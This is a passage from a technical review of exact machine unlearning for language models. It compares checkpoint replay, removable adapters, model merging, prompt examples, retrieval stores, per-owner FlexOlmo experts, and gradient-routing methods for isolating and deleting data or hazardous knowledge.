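Replay must start from a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the removed data. Donaghy and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. OPEN-1B stores each weight in 2 bytes and the optimizer's two running averages in 8, so each checkpoint takes up about 16 gigabytes. The full set of 810 takes up about 13 terabytes. Larger models need proportionally more storage.

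Developers can manage with far fewer. With $n$ evenly spaced checkpoints, the last one saved before the removed data first appears is, on average, $1/(2n)$ of the run earlier than necessary. Twenty checkpoints would add about 2.5% of the run to a typical replay and take up only a third of a terabyte. If all the removable data is at the end of the run, the developer can save checkpoints often there and rarely before. A few early checkpoints are still useful in case someone withdraws data that the developer expected to keep.

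The developer also has to store the entire retain set, in the exact form the model read, for as long as removal might be needed. This is awkward for personal data, which under privacy law organisations generally should not keep longer than necessary. If the developer deletes part of the retain set to comply, a later replay will have to leave that part out too.

Every old checkpoint saved after training first used the forget set still contains its influence. The developer has to delete these checkpoints, including backups, and replace them with new ones saved during the replay. Otherwise, an engineer who resumes training from an old checkpoint will bring the removed data's influence back. Replays for later requests have to use the new checkpoints and log, or start from a checkpoint saved before training used any of the data removed so far. Abdullah X tested only one removal at a time, so the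 experiments do not show how well this works over a long series of requests. Donaghy and colleagues published OPEN-1B's intermediate checkpoints so that outsiders could verify the training. A developer who publishes checkpoints cannot delete the copies that other people have downloaded.

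## Keeping removable data in adapters, prompts and external stores

Replaying a training run takes so much computation because the removed data influenced the main model's weights. A developer can prevent that influence by training the main model only on data that is unlikely to need removal, then freezing its weights. The removable data goes into an attachment, such as a small set of added parameters, a few examples in the prompt, or a database that the model searches while it runs. The developer can then remove data by deleting or rebuilding the attachment. *FlexOlmo*'s experts are much larger attachments that work the same way.

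### When deleting an attachment is exact

Let $\theta_0$ be the frozen base, $D_i$ the data from source $i$, and $r_i$ the random choices made in processing it. If the developer builds each attachment separately, then

$$a_i = T(\theta_0, D_i, r_i),$$

and the whole system is $(\theta_0, a_1, \dots, a_n)$. Deleting $a_i$ leaves the system that the same procedure would have built without source $i$, so removal is exact.

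This fails if anything learned from $D_i$ gets into the base model, for example if a developer trains the next base model on the full system's answers. It also fails if several sources share a component that learned from $D_i$, such as a network that decides which adapter to use or a setting tuned on all the data. The developer has to rebuild such components after each removal or freeze them before using any removable data.

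### Adapters trained on slices

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune a model without changing its original weights. A layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix $\overline{W}$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns. LoRA freezes this matrix and adds the product of two thin ones:

$$W = \overline{W} + X^\top Y, \qquad X, Y \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times d}.$$

Only $X$ and $Y$ change during training. If $d$ is 4,096 and $r$ is 16, together they contain about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many as the frozen matrix. Setting $X$ and $Y$ to zero restores the original layer.

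The simplest design gives each source its own adapter, but a small source may not provide enough data to train a good one. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, propose S3T, which lets several sources share a model. It works as follows:

1. Divide the fine-tuning data into shards, each with its own model, and divide each shard into slices, as in SISA.
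2. Train adapters in the top layers of the network on slice 1, with all other adapters switched off.
3. Freeze those adapters and train the ones in the next layers down on slices 1 and 2. Continue downwards, adding a slice each time.
4. To remove a record from slice 3, switch off the adapters first trained at stage 3 and at every later stage.

The adapters that stay on were never trained on slice 3, so the record has no influence on them. The developer doesn't need to retrain anything or load an old checkpoint. However, the model also loses what it learned from the rest of slice 3 and from all later slices. It matches a model whose training stopped after slice 2, whereas the retraining reference would be trained on all the remaining data.

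If a shard's model is trained on slice 1 first, removing a record from that slice would switch off every adapter. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore train several copies on the slices in different orders. With four slices, the orders could be 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a removal from slice 1, the developer uses the fourth copy, which still has what it learned from slices 2, 3 and 4. After a later removal from slice 2, the developer can use the third copy, which still has what it learned from slices 3 and 4. If some slices are more likely to receive removal requests, the developer can choose orders that place them late.

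The system needs full retraining once every copy in every shard has lost its first slice. With $m$ shards, $L$ slices per shard and $B$ orders, where $B$ is at most $L$, the expected number of requests before this happens is at most about

$$mL\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{mB}\right).$$

For 5 shards and 4 slices, this gives 46 requests with one order and 72 with four orders. In an image test with the same shard and slice counts, SISA without retraining ran out of working models after about 40 requests.

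The extra orders have to be trained in advance. If computation is proportional to the amount of data times the number of layers being trained, one order with four slices takes five eighths of the computation of ordinary adapter training, so four orders take 2.5 times as much as ordinary training. Storage is a smaller problem. For a 1.2-gigabyte image model, going from one order to six increased the adapters' size from 0.21 to 1.26 gigabytes and the average number of requests before full retraining from 66 to 124. Over 1,000 requests on another image task, SISA took 2.8 times as long as S3T to handle deletions, and retraining after every request took 25 times as long as S3T.

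Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also fine-tuned three Llama models to follow instructions. This table shows the models' percentage scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

| Model | Test | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | S3T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | 41.3 | 43.3 | 43.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | TruthfulQA | 39.0 | 46.3 | 43.0 |
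| Llama 2 13B | MMLU | 50.5 | 51.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | TruthfulQA | 36.9 | 38.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | MMLU | 62.2 | 59.2 | 59.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | TruthfulQA | 43.9 | 46.6 | 48.5 |

S3T did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. But fine-tuning changed the MMLU scores by 3 points or less, and lowered one of them, so these results show little about how well S3T would teach a model new facts. For the same reason, it isn't surprising that switching off slices barely affected most of the Llama scores. Switching off slices considerably reduced some text-classification scores with RoBERTa, a weaker base model that depended more on fine-tuning.

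### Merging separately trained models

SISA and S3T have to run one model per shard for every query. Merging avoids this by combining the fine-tuned models into one. In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each data source, average the weight changes, and add the average to the base model.

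Subtraction works here because each copy trains alone, though it failed in the earlier toy run. Suppose three copies of the model start with a weight of 0, and each trains on one record, moving its weight halfway to that record's target. The weight becomes 4 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C, and the average is about 2.67. Removing A's 4 leaves an average of 2, the same as merging only B and C.

To save storage, Kuo and colleagues keep only the combined change. When a source withdraws, they fine-tune a copy on its data again and subtract the resulting change. This requires them to still have the withdrawn data and to repeat the original fine-tuning exactly, on the same software and hardware. Rounding in the subtraction could also leave a tiny trace. Keeping each source's change separately avoids these problems, and with LoRA it takes little space. The separate adapters for 2,500 Reddit users took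 up 95 gigabytes.

The larger problem is that merging many models makes the result worse. With 200 of TOFU's invented authors as sources, the merged model did about as well as the base model without fine-tuning. Other researchers had improved merged models with masks, which record the merged changes to apply for each source. But they computed each mask by comparing a source's own model with the merged one, so every mask depended on every source. After removing one of 500 sources, Kuo and colleagues would have had to fine-tune the other 499 models again to rebuild the masks.

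SIFT-Masks chooses a random direction, up or down, for every weight before training begins. Training on a source can move each weight only in its chosen direction or leave it unchanged. Each source's mask records which weights moved, so it depends only on that source's data and the random directions. The mask uses one bit per weight, compared with 32 bits for an ordinary weight.

In the test with 2,500 Reddit users, the models had to identify which forum a comment came from.

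| Method | Accuracy | Storage for the adapters and masks |
|---|---|---|
| A separate adapter for each user | 86% | 95 GB |
| One adapter trained on all users | 74% | 0.04 GB |
| Plain merging | 59% | 0.04 GB |
| SIFT-Masks | 82% | 3 GB |

SIFT-Masks did better than joint training on Reddit comments because different users' comments can conflict. Joint training was more accurate on Stack Overflow questions, where a model learns similar things from different users' data. SIFT-Masks also requires the system to identify whose mask to apply, so it is better suited to a service personalized for each customer than to a general chatbot, whose users may ask about something from any source.

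Kuo and colleagues report that removal takes up to 250 times less computation than repeating the joint fine-tuning. This figure is based on the number of sources the developer has to retrain on over 500 successive removals. The difference in training steps is smaller, at up to 40 times, because fine-tuning on one source took 20 steps and joint fine-tuning took up to 800.

### Examples in the prompt

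A developer can also adapt a model through in-context learning, which means putting a few solved examples before each question instead of training the model. *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning* (Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues, 2024) studies how to remove data from a system adapted this way. It is an earlier version of *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs*.

Deleting a withdrawn example from the prompt may not be enough, because it may have influenced the choice of the other examples. One selection method represents each example's meaning as a list of numbers, groups similar examples into clusters, and picks the example nearest the centre of each cluster. Removing any example from the dataset, even one outside the prompt, can move a centre and change which example is nearest, so exact removal requires repeating the selection on the whole remaining dataset.

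Muresanu and colleagues' method, ERASE, rounds the centres to a coarse grid. Removing one record from a large dataset rarely moves a centre far enough to change its rounded position, so the developer usually only has to check that the rounded positions are the same. The expected work per removal doesn't depend on the size of the dataset or the model. On four tasks where the choice of examples mattered, ERASE was about as accurate as the method without rounding.

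However, the examples make every prompt longer. Muresanu and colleagues compare the methods by how many queries a system can answer per removal request before it uses more computation than ordinary fine-tuning with retraining. If $U$ is the computation for a removal and $I$ the computation for a query, the limit is

$$\frac{U_{\text{fine-tuning}} - U_{\text{prompt}}}{I_{\text{prompt}} - I_{\text{fine-tuning}}}.$$

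On a task about sports, removing a record from a fine-tuned Llama model took 71 trillion operations on average, while removing one from the prompt system took almost none. However, each query took 7 billion operations with the fine-tuned model and 20.7 billion with two examples in the prompt. The two-example prompt therefore uses less computation overall only below about 5,200 queries per removal request. The limit is 2,700 for SISA with four shards and 2,600 for a prompt with four examples. On a task with longer inputs, the limit for two examples is about 440.

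A popular service could easily answer more than 5,200 queries between removal requests. Handling those requests in batches also favors fine-tuning. On the other hand, a service can reduce the computation that long prompts require by storing and reusing its calculations for the fixed examples, though it would have to delete them after a removal.

Muresanu and colleagues found that three or four examples in the prompt worked as well as fine-tuning on several of the 15 tasks they tested but worse on others, and they could not explain the difference. Their fine-tuned models stopped improving after only about 20 training examples. In-context learning is a reasonable way to teach a narrow task, but a few examples can't replace a publisher's archive.

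### Text in a searchable store

An external store can hold far more text than a prompt. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter base model on public-domain text and permissively licensed software and conversations. They kept legally riskier text, such as news and recent books, in a store that the model searches only at inference.

For every token in the store, the system saves a list of numbers representing the text before it. When the model is about to predict a token, the system finds the stored passages most similar to the current text and looks up which tokens followed them. It then mixes these with the base's own prediction:

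$$P(y\mid x)=\lambda P_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)P_{\text{store}}(y\mid x).$$

To remove an article, the developer deletes its entries from the store. No trained weights need to change, because the frozen base, which also produces the lists of numbers, never trained on the article. But many fast search indexes group their entries into clusters computed from the whole store, so exact removal may also require rebuilding the index.

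Min and colleagues compared SILO with Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on riskier text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

| Text | SILO base alone | With the store | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
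| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| Books | 19.3 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Average of eight kinds of text | 19.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

The store closed about 90% of the average gap, but the comparison favours SILO. Each kind of text had its own store of similar text, whereas a general system would have to search everything at once. Pythia was compared without a store, though it also improved when Min and colleagues gave it one. A simpler method, which retrieves a passage and puts it in the prompt, reduced SILO's average perplexity only to 16.9.

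*SILO Language Models* tested removal with the Harry Potter novels. For each book, it measured how well SILO predicted the text with the other six books in the store, and again with none of them. The average perplexity was 12.9 with the other books and 16.5 without them, compared with 17.4 for the base model alone. Deleting the books therefore removed most of the store's benefit.

Searching the store at every token makes the system much slower, and the store is large. Each entry contains 2,048 numbers, so a billion tokens take up about 4 terabytes at two bytes per number. OLMo's 4.6 trillion training tokens would take up almost 19 petabytes before compression. The store also contains the original text, so the developer may still need permission to keep it, and the model can copy from it word for word.

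### Facts in a database

Limited-memory language models store individual facts in a database instead of whole texts. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, used a language model to mark facts, such as Napoleon's date of birth, in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They put 54.6 million facts into a database and inserted a database query before each fact in the text. The training loss excludes the tokens that state the fact, so the model learns to write the query instead of memorizing the answer.

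In a 382-million-parameter model, this raised the share of correct facts in generated biographies from 14.0% to 31.9%, close to the 34.0% achieved by the much larger Llama 2 7B. General language ability stayed about the same. The method handles only short facts about named things, and the queries add tokens during both training and use.

Deleting a database entry is not exact removal, because the base model was trained on the same articles. The loss excludes the fact itself, but the fact is still part of the input when the model learns to predict the words that follow, so it can affect the weights. This design is therefore localization, and evidence that deletion works has to come from tests. With the database off, the model still completed 38.5% of short factual statements correctly, compared with 58.1% with it on. Some of the correct completions may have been guesses, but Zhao and colleagues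 acknowledge that some facts remain in the weights.

They also deleted the entries for 5% of TOFU's data. In a statistical test, the model's answers about the deleted authors did not differ significantly from those of a model never trained on that data. The deletion did not harm the model's other abilities. *Co-LMLM* (2026), which describes a newer version of the design, reports a similar result.

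*Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (Raeesi and Roed, 2026) tested 12,228 deletions of individual facts. The researchers removed each fact from the database, along with versions that used other names for the same things, then asked the model about it with database searches on and off. With searches off, the model gave the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time. However, the system still encouraged the model to write a query and then returned "unknown", so the test may have missed facts that the model could recall in other ways.

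More of the deleted answers came back when searches were on. In one example, the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States was deleted, but the model found the answer in another entry that gave the city as the seat of government. The deletion had covered the named fact but not its whole removal closure, which includes other entries that reveal the same answer. Deleted answers came back 0.7% of the time on Zhao and colleagues' database and 13.6% of the time on small databases designed to contain many such entries. Before deletion, the model had answered only about a third of the questions on those small databases correctly, so around 40% of its correct answers survived.

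### Data that is already in the base

All these designs require the developer to identify removable data before training the base model. The S3T, merging and prompt experiments, like the replay tests, all started from ordinary pretrained models, so their guarantees don't cover pretraining data.

Min and colleagues tried to build a cleaner base, but it still contains data that people could ask to have removed. They did not filter out personal details, and some books in the public domain in the United States are still under copyright elsewhere. The restrictions also made the base worse. Across 14 kinds of text, its average perplexity without a store was 17.3, compared with 11.4 for Pythia. A base trained only on public-domain text, mostly legal documents, reached 29.1.

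A weak base also limits what the attachments can add. When Kuo and colleagues used a base with 70 million parameters instead of 700 million, SIFT-Masks' accuracy on a Reddit test with fewer users fell from 78% to 29%. Developers therefore have a reason to train the base on as much data as possible, which makes the training data more likely to include something they will have to remove.

A developer could keep material on hazardous subjects in an adapter and give the adapter only to approved users. Roland and colleagues use this design as a baseline for their removable modules. But the base model may still learn part of a hazardous subject from ordinary science texts that nobody labelled as hazardous.

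Even a few mistakes in sorting the data can make later removal much more work. Suppose 1,000 documents are withdrawn, and the developer had put 950 in an external store and 50 in the base model's training data. Deleting the 950 takes little work. If the other 50 were scattered at random through pretraining, removing them by replay would require repeating about 98% of the run on average. A developer who is unsure about a source can keep it out of the base model and accept some loss of quality, or train the base model on it last so that a replay is short.

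## Training a separate expert for each data owner

Adapters are small, so one may not be able to hold everything in a publisher's archive or a hospital's records. Developers can instead attach much larger components to a frozen model. In FlexOlmo, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), each data owner trains a component with billions of parameters, and deleting that component removes the owner's data.

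FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts. Each layer of an ordinary language model has an attention part, which lets a token draw on earlier ones, and a feedforward network, which then processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces the feedforward network with several parallel ones, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Normally all the experts train together on all the data. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) reports that such experts tend to specialise in things like prepositions and punctuation, so deleting one would not remove any particular owner's data.

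### Earlier designs

In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) gave each of eight kinds of text, such as court opinions and Reddit comments, its own expert. Each document updated only the expert for its kind of text, but all documents updated the shared attention layers, so Gururangan and colleagues say that deleting an expert does not guarantee forgetting. To see how much remained, they retrained a small model without each kind of text in turn, replacing the missing text with old books. Deleting an expert raised the average perplexity on its text from 18.2 to 28.5, while the retrained models reached 30.6. On six of the eight kinds, the model with the deleted expert still predicted the text better than the retrained one, which suggests that the shared layers had retained some information from that text.

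DEMix is also poorly suited to small sources. Each expert starts from random weights and trains only on its own text, and all experts get the same amount of training. The smallest of the eight sets had 700 million words and the largest 25 billion, so training repeats the smallest about 36 times as often as the largest. Gururangan and colleagues assumed that every set was large enough and left rare kinds of text to future work. An expert trained on a source with only a few million words would probably memorize the text or learn little of general use.

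*Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan et al., 2022) removes the shared layers. It trains a seed model, copies it for each kind of text, and trains every copy separately. To predict a token, the system averages the copies' predictions, giving more weight to copies that suit the text. Deleting a copy removes its data completely if the seed model never trained on that data. With a seed trained on all eight kinds of text, average perplexity was 17.2, and deleting the relevant copy raised it by 9.4. With a seed trained only on JavaScript code, perplexity was 19.2 and rose by 13.6. The system was somewhat worse with the JavaScript seed, but it still beat a single model trained with the same computation, which scored 19.8.

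Dividing the data by source was essential. In tests with copies of 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity was 14.6 when each copy trained on its own kind of text, compared with 16.3 for a single model and 18.9 when the researchers divided the same data at random, as SISA usually does.

When Li and colleagues expanded the system to 64 kinds of text, they started new copies from averages of existing ones. Deleting an early copy would leave its influence in the later ones, so exact removal requires every copy to start from the seed. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) also loses the separation between copies, because it joins them into one mixture of experts, averages their attention layers, and then fine-tunes the whole model.

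### How FlexOlmo trains its experts

FlexOlmo avoids this joint training by freezing everything the owners share:

1. The developer trains a public model on data that it doesn't expect anyone to withdraw.
2. Each owner takes a copy and adds a second feedforward network to every layer, which starts as a duplicate of the public one.
3. The owner trains only the duplicate networks and their router entries on its own data. The attention layers and the public networks stay frozen.
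4. The owner sends the new weights to the developer, who places all the owners' experts beside the public one.

The owners never share their data or train their experts together. The experts still work together because each was trained to work with the same frozen public expert. Without this training, the average score in a test with four experts fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

The router has one entry for each expert in every layer. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of 4,096 numbers that represents a token, and $\mathbf{r}_i$ is the entry for expert $M_i$, the expert's score is $s_i = \mathbf{r}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}$. The router picks the set $K$ of experts with the highest scores and mixes their outputs:

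$$\mathbf{y}=\sum_{i\in K} p_i\,M_i(\mathbf{x}).$$

The shares $p_i$ come from the softmax function, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. An existing embedding model converts 1,000 of the owner's documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The entry starts as the average of these lists, and the owner then trains the entry along with the expert.

During training, each expert competes only with the public one, so it may also claim text that would suit another owner's expert better. To make it more selective, the method adds a negative number $b_i$ to its score. The expert then beats the public one only if

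$$s_i + b_i > s_{\text{pub}}.$$

After joining the experts, the developer can also tune all the router entries together on public documents that resemble each owner's data. To find these documents, a small classifier learns to tell 250,000 of the owner's documents from 250,000 public ones, then selects the public documents most similar to the owner's.

### Results

FlexOlmo trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of web text, then seven experts on 50 billion tokens each. It simulated the data owners with sets of news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. The combined model has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them for each token. FlexOlmo tested this model on 31 tasks.

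| Model | Average | Mathematics | News writing | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 42.4 | 8.2 | 76.0 | 1.1 |
| Best single expert | 41.8 | 53.1 | 77.7 | 21.0 |
| Branch-Train-Merge, using two models at a time | 47.6 | 23.1 | 73.6 | 24.0 |
| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 51.3 | 52.1 | 78.2 | 18.6 |
| FlexOlmo with router tuning | 52.4 | 48.5 | 80.7 | 17.2 |

The comparison with joint training used only four experts (public, mathematics, educational text and code) and 24 tasks. FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while the better of two weight-averaging methods scored 42.2. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation as FlexOlmo, but it processed only half as much data because joint training takes about twice the computation per token. It scored 51.5 when it trained on as much data as FlexOlmo. Separate training therefore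 produces a worse model than joint training if the developer has the extra computation available.

In another test, the team added mathematics and code experts to a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens. The resulting FlexOlmo model averaged 52.8, compared with 49.8 for OLMo 2 7B, which was trained further from the same checkpoint using the same amount of computation. But FlexOlmo needed 2.5 times as much computation to run.

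### What happens when an owner leaves

To simulate a withdrawal, the team deleted the news expert, which made the model worse at writing news but barely affected other tasks. A newsletter from Ai2 (2025) quotes a description of opting out "without any major damage". That fits the news test, but the public model could already write news almost as well as the full one. The public model scored only 8.2 in mathematics, so deleting the mathematics expert would probably remove most of the full model's mathematical ability unless another owner had similar data.

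*FlexOlmo* also describes an attempt to extract training text. The team prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and generated ten continuations per document. A document counted as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original.

| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, never trained on the mathematics data | 0.1% |
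| Separate model trained on the mathematics data | 1.6% |
| FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert | 0.7% |

The team did not report an extraction rate for FlexOlmo after deleting the mathematics expert. The extraction results matter more for owners deciding whether to share an expert, because some of their text may be recoverable from its weights. For sensitive data, the team recommends training the expert with differential privacy. Withdrawing an expert doesn't remove copies that other people have downloaded, and Ai2 has published six of the seven experts.

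### Whether the removal is exact

Without router tuning, removal is exact, as with separately built adapters, because no other expert or router entry depends on the departing owner's data. The developer can delete the owner's expert and router entries without retraining anything.

Router tuning breaks this guarantee. The owner's documents train the classifier, which selects the public documents used to adjust every other owner's router entries. If the developer deletes only the departing owner's expert and entries, the other entries keep a trace of that owner's data. The trace is probably slight, because the whole router has only about a million numbers and the tuning text is public. Removing it completely would require the developer to restore the untuned entries and repeat the tuning without the documents selected for that owner. The original tuning used 5 billion tokens, a tenth of what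 one expert trained on. A developer could also skip the tuning, which would lower the average score by about one point.

The guarantee also depends on how well the developer separated the owners' data from the public data. FlexOlmo drew its news set and its public set from the same web crawl, using a classifier to identify news pages. Any news article the classifier missed went into the public model's training data and would still influence the model after the news expert was removed.

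### Post-training

FlexOlmo's method covers only pretraining. If the developer later fine-tuned the shared layers with all the experts switched on, the owners' data would influence those layers too. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) tried post-training each expert separately and found that keeping the shared layers frozen no longer worked. For example, an expert for using software tools scored 20.3 on that skill when the token embeddings were frozen and 46.4 when they were trained too.

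The BAR method lets each expert change some or all of the shared layers during post-training. It then averages the changed layers across experts and trains the router on examples sampled from every subject. With four added experts, the model averaged 49.1, compared with 50.5 for a model retrained on all the data together.

To remove one of these experts exactly, the developer would have to average the shared layers again without that expert's version, then repeat the router training without its examples. This is possible if the developer has kept every expert's version of the shared layers. Morrison and colleagues added and replaced experts but did not test removing them, though their results from adding experts give some idea of the effect. When they added the safety expert last, the safety score rose from 74.9 to 94.0 and the other scores changed by less than 2 points.

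EMO lets groups of experts gradually specialise in subjects during training, because Wang and colleagues consider fixed subject labels too restrictive. It restricts all the tokens in a document to the same limited pool of experts. Running the model with only a quarter of its experts saved memory and lowered scores by about 1 percentage point. However, each expert trains on documents from many owners, so deleting experts cannot remove one owner's data.

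### How the model grows with more owners

Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexMoRE*, count 4.33 billion parameters for each FlexOlmo expert. The shared layers and the public expert add about 7.3 billion, so a model with $n$ owners has roughly

$$7.3 + 4.33\,n$$

billion parameters. That is 440 billion for 100 owners and 4.3 trillion for 1,000. The computation per token hardly grows, because the router still picks only four experts, but the system has to keep all of them available.

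This growth was a problem for Danish Foundation Models, a project that develops open language models for Danish. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) explains that the project wants hospitals, universities and public bodies to contribute without sharing their data, but many of its partners lack the hardware for a large set of full-sized experts. Researchers connected with the project therefore developed FlexMoRE, which replaces most full-sized experts with adapters. Each adapter approximates the difference between an owner's expert and the public one with two thin matrices, as in LoRA.

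For a model with six of FlexOlmo's experts, this reduced the total from 33.27 billion parameters to 10.75 billion and raised the average score from 45.5 to 47.2. Deletion can still be exact, since each adapter depends only on one owner's expert and the public one. Pirchert and colleagues chose the adapter sizes using some of the same tests that count towards the final score, which may have inflated the result. They also shrank the news expert by 99.96% but did not test it on news writing, so we can't tell whether such a small adapter keeps what a publisher's archive contributes. The experiment used Ai2's published experts, not data from Danish institutions.

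FlexOlmo's simulated owners also had very different kinds of data. Two hospitals or two newspapers would probably have similar router entries, so their experts would compete for the same four places. The experiments don't show how well the router would handle hundreds of such experts.

### Which demands this design suits

Separate experts work best when a whole organisation withdraws, such as when a publisher's licence ends or a hospital leaves a project. The developer can remove that organisation's expert on the agreed date and keep serving the rest of the model. The developer can also switch off an expert for only some users, for example if a licence allows research but not commercial use.

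An owner needs a lot of data to train a full-sized expert. The smallest simulated owner, Reddit, had 9.9 billion tokens. A newspaper with a million articles of 1,000 tokens each would have 1 billion, and training on 50 billion tokens would repeat every article 50 times. The developer could give the newspaper an adapter instead, or train one expert for several publishers. But if one of those publishers left, the developer would have to retrain the shared expert on the remaining publishers' data.

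An expert works like a shard for its owner's data. If a patient asks a hospital to remove a record, the hospital has to retrain its expert without it, which takes 50 billion tokens instead of the 1.35 trillion used to train the whole model. Removing a person's records is much harder when they are scattered across several owners, because each of those owners has to retrain its expert. If the records were also in the public data, the developer has to retrain the public model, and then every owner has to retrain its expert, because all the experts started from the old public model.

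## Steering hazardous knowledge into removable modules during training

Training a separate expert for each data owner works because each owner can supply a known collection of text. But text on hazardous subjects is scattered across many sources and hard to label completely. Some researchers therefore train one model on all the data and control which weights the hazardous text changes. The developer can later delete those weights for a public release, or keep them for approved users such as a vaccine laboratory.

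### Gradient routing

Training works backwards from the loss, layer by layer, to find how each weight contributed to the error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed adding multipliers to this backward calculation. If part $v$ of a network feeds into later parts $u$, the modified gradient for example $i$ is

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u}\alpha^{i}_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

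Setting every multiplier $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary training. A multiplier of 0 blocks the gradient at that connection, so the example doesn't update the weights behind it through that connection. The multipliers don't change the forward calculation, so the model still uses all its weights to make a prediction.

To test removal, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, about a fifth of the data. They added extra neurons to some layers, used gradient routing to direct learning from words in those stories to the extra neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. A few steps of ordinary fine-tuning then repaired some of the damage. When every forest story had a label, filtering those stories out of training withstood retraining on 64 of them better than the other removal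 methods did. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, especially when they routed more data.

Cloud and colleagues suggest an explanation, which they call absorption, for how the method could beat filtering on stories nobody had labelled. The labelled stories teach the extra neurons to predict text about forests. Those neurons also help predict unlabelled forest stories, and because they already do this well, the other weights have less error left to correct. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to one of a model's internal dimensions, and words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became aligned with it.

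They also tried to remove virology knowledge from a model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 words and word pieces, including "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons damaged the whole model, raising the loss by 1.94 on ordinary educational text and 1.69 on hazardous biology. After 32 steps of repair and a relearning test on two biology documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on hazardous biology but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text. The biology figure was almost the same, 0.17, when they excluded the routed words and word pieces from the measurement, so the model had lost more than those words. However, training on two documents is a very mild test of whether the model can relearn the knowledge.

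### Selective gradient masking

A later version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), does less damage. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve one attention head and 64 feedforward neurons in every layer for the subject they want to remove. They treat three kinds of text differently:

- For text labelled as belonging to the subject, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
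- For text confidently labelled as something else, the reserved weights are off, and the other weights learn to manage without them.
- For everything else, training is normal and all the weights can change.

The program computes the full gradient, then sets it to zero for the weights that should stay the same. The original method blocked the gradient partway through the network, which distorted the updates to earlier layers. It also allowed the labelled text to change some weights outside the reserved part.

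Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its Spanish. They left some Spanish text unlabelled and measured how much the remaining weights had learned from it. With 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, the model was as good at Spanish after deletion as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. Leakage, the ratio of the second number to the first, was therefore about 0.7%. With filtering it would be 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. The model was somewhat worse at English than one trained with filtering.

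They also looked for absorption directly, by measuring which weights unlabelled text would change. Unlabelled Spanish text produced much larger updates to the reserved weights than English text did. But the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size can't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked.

In the second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia. The forget set was the articles that Wikipedia's topic classifier labeled as biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only those articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. This table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss.

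| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Culture, geography, history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% less | 7% less | 10% more |
| Strict filter | 96% less | 67% less | 15% more |
| SGTM | 99% less | 38% less | 5% less |

The filtered models did better than ordinarily trained ones on the last group because their training used the saved computation on more text of that kind. SGTM removed the most biology knowledge. It kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did, but far less than the weak filter did.

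In the relearning test, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it was as good at biology as a model trained on all the data.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, an approximate unlearning method | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

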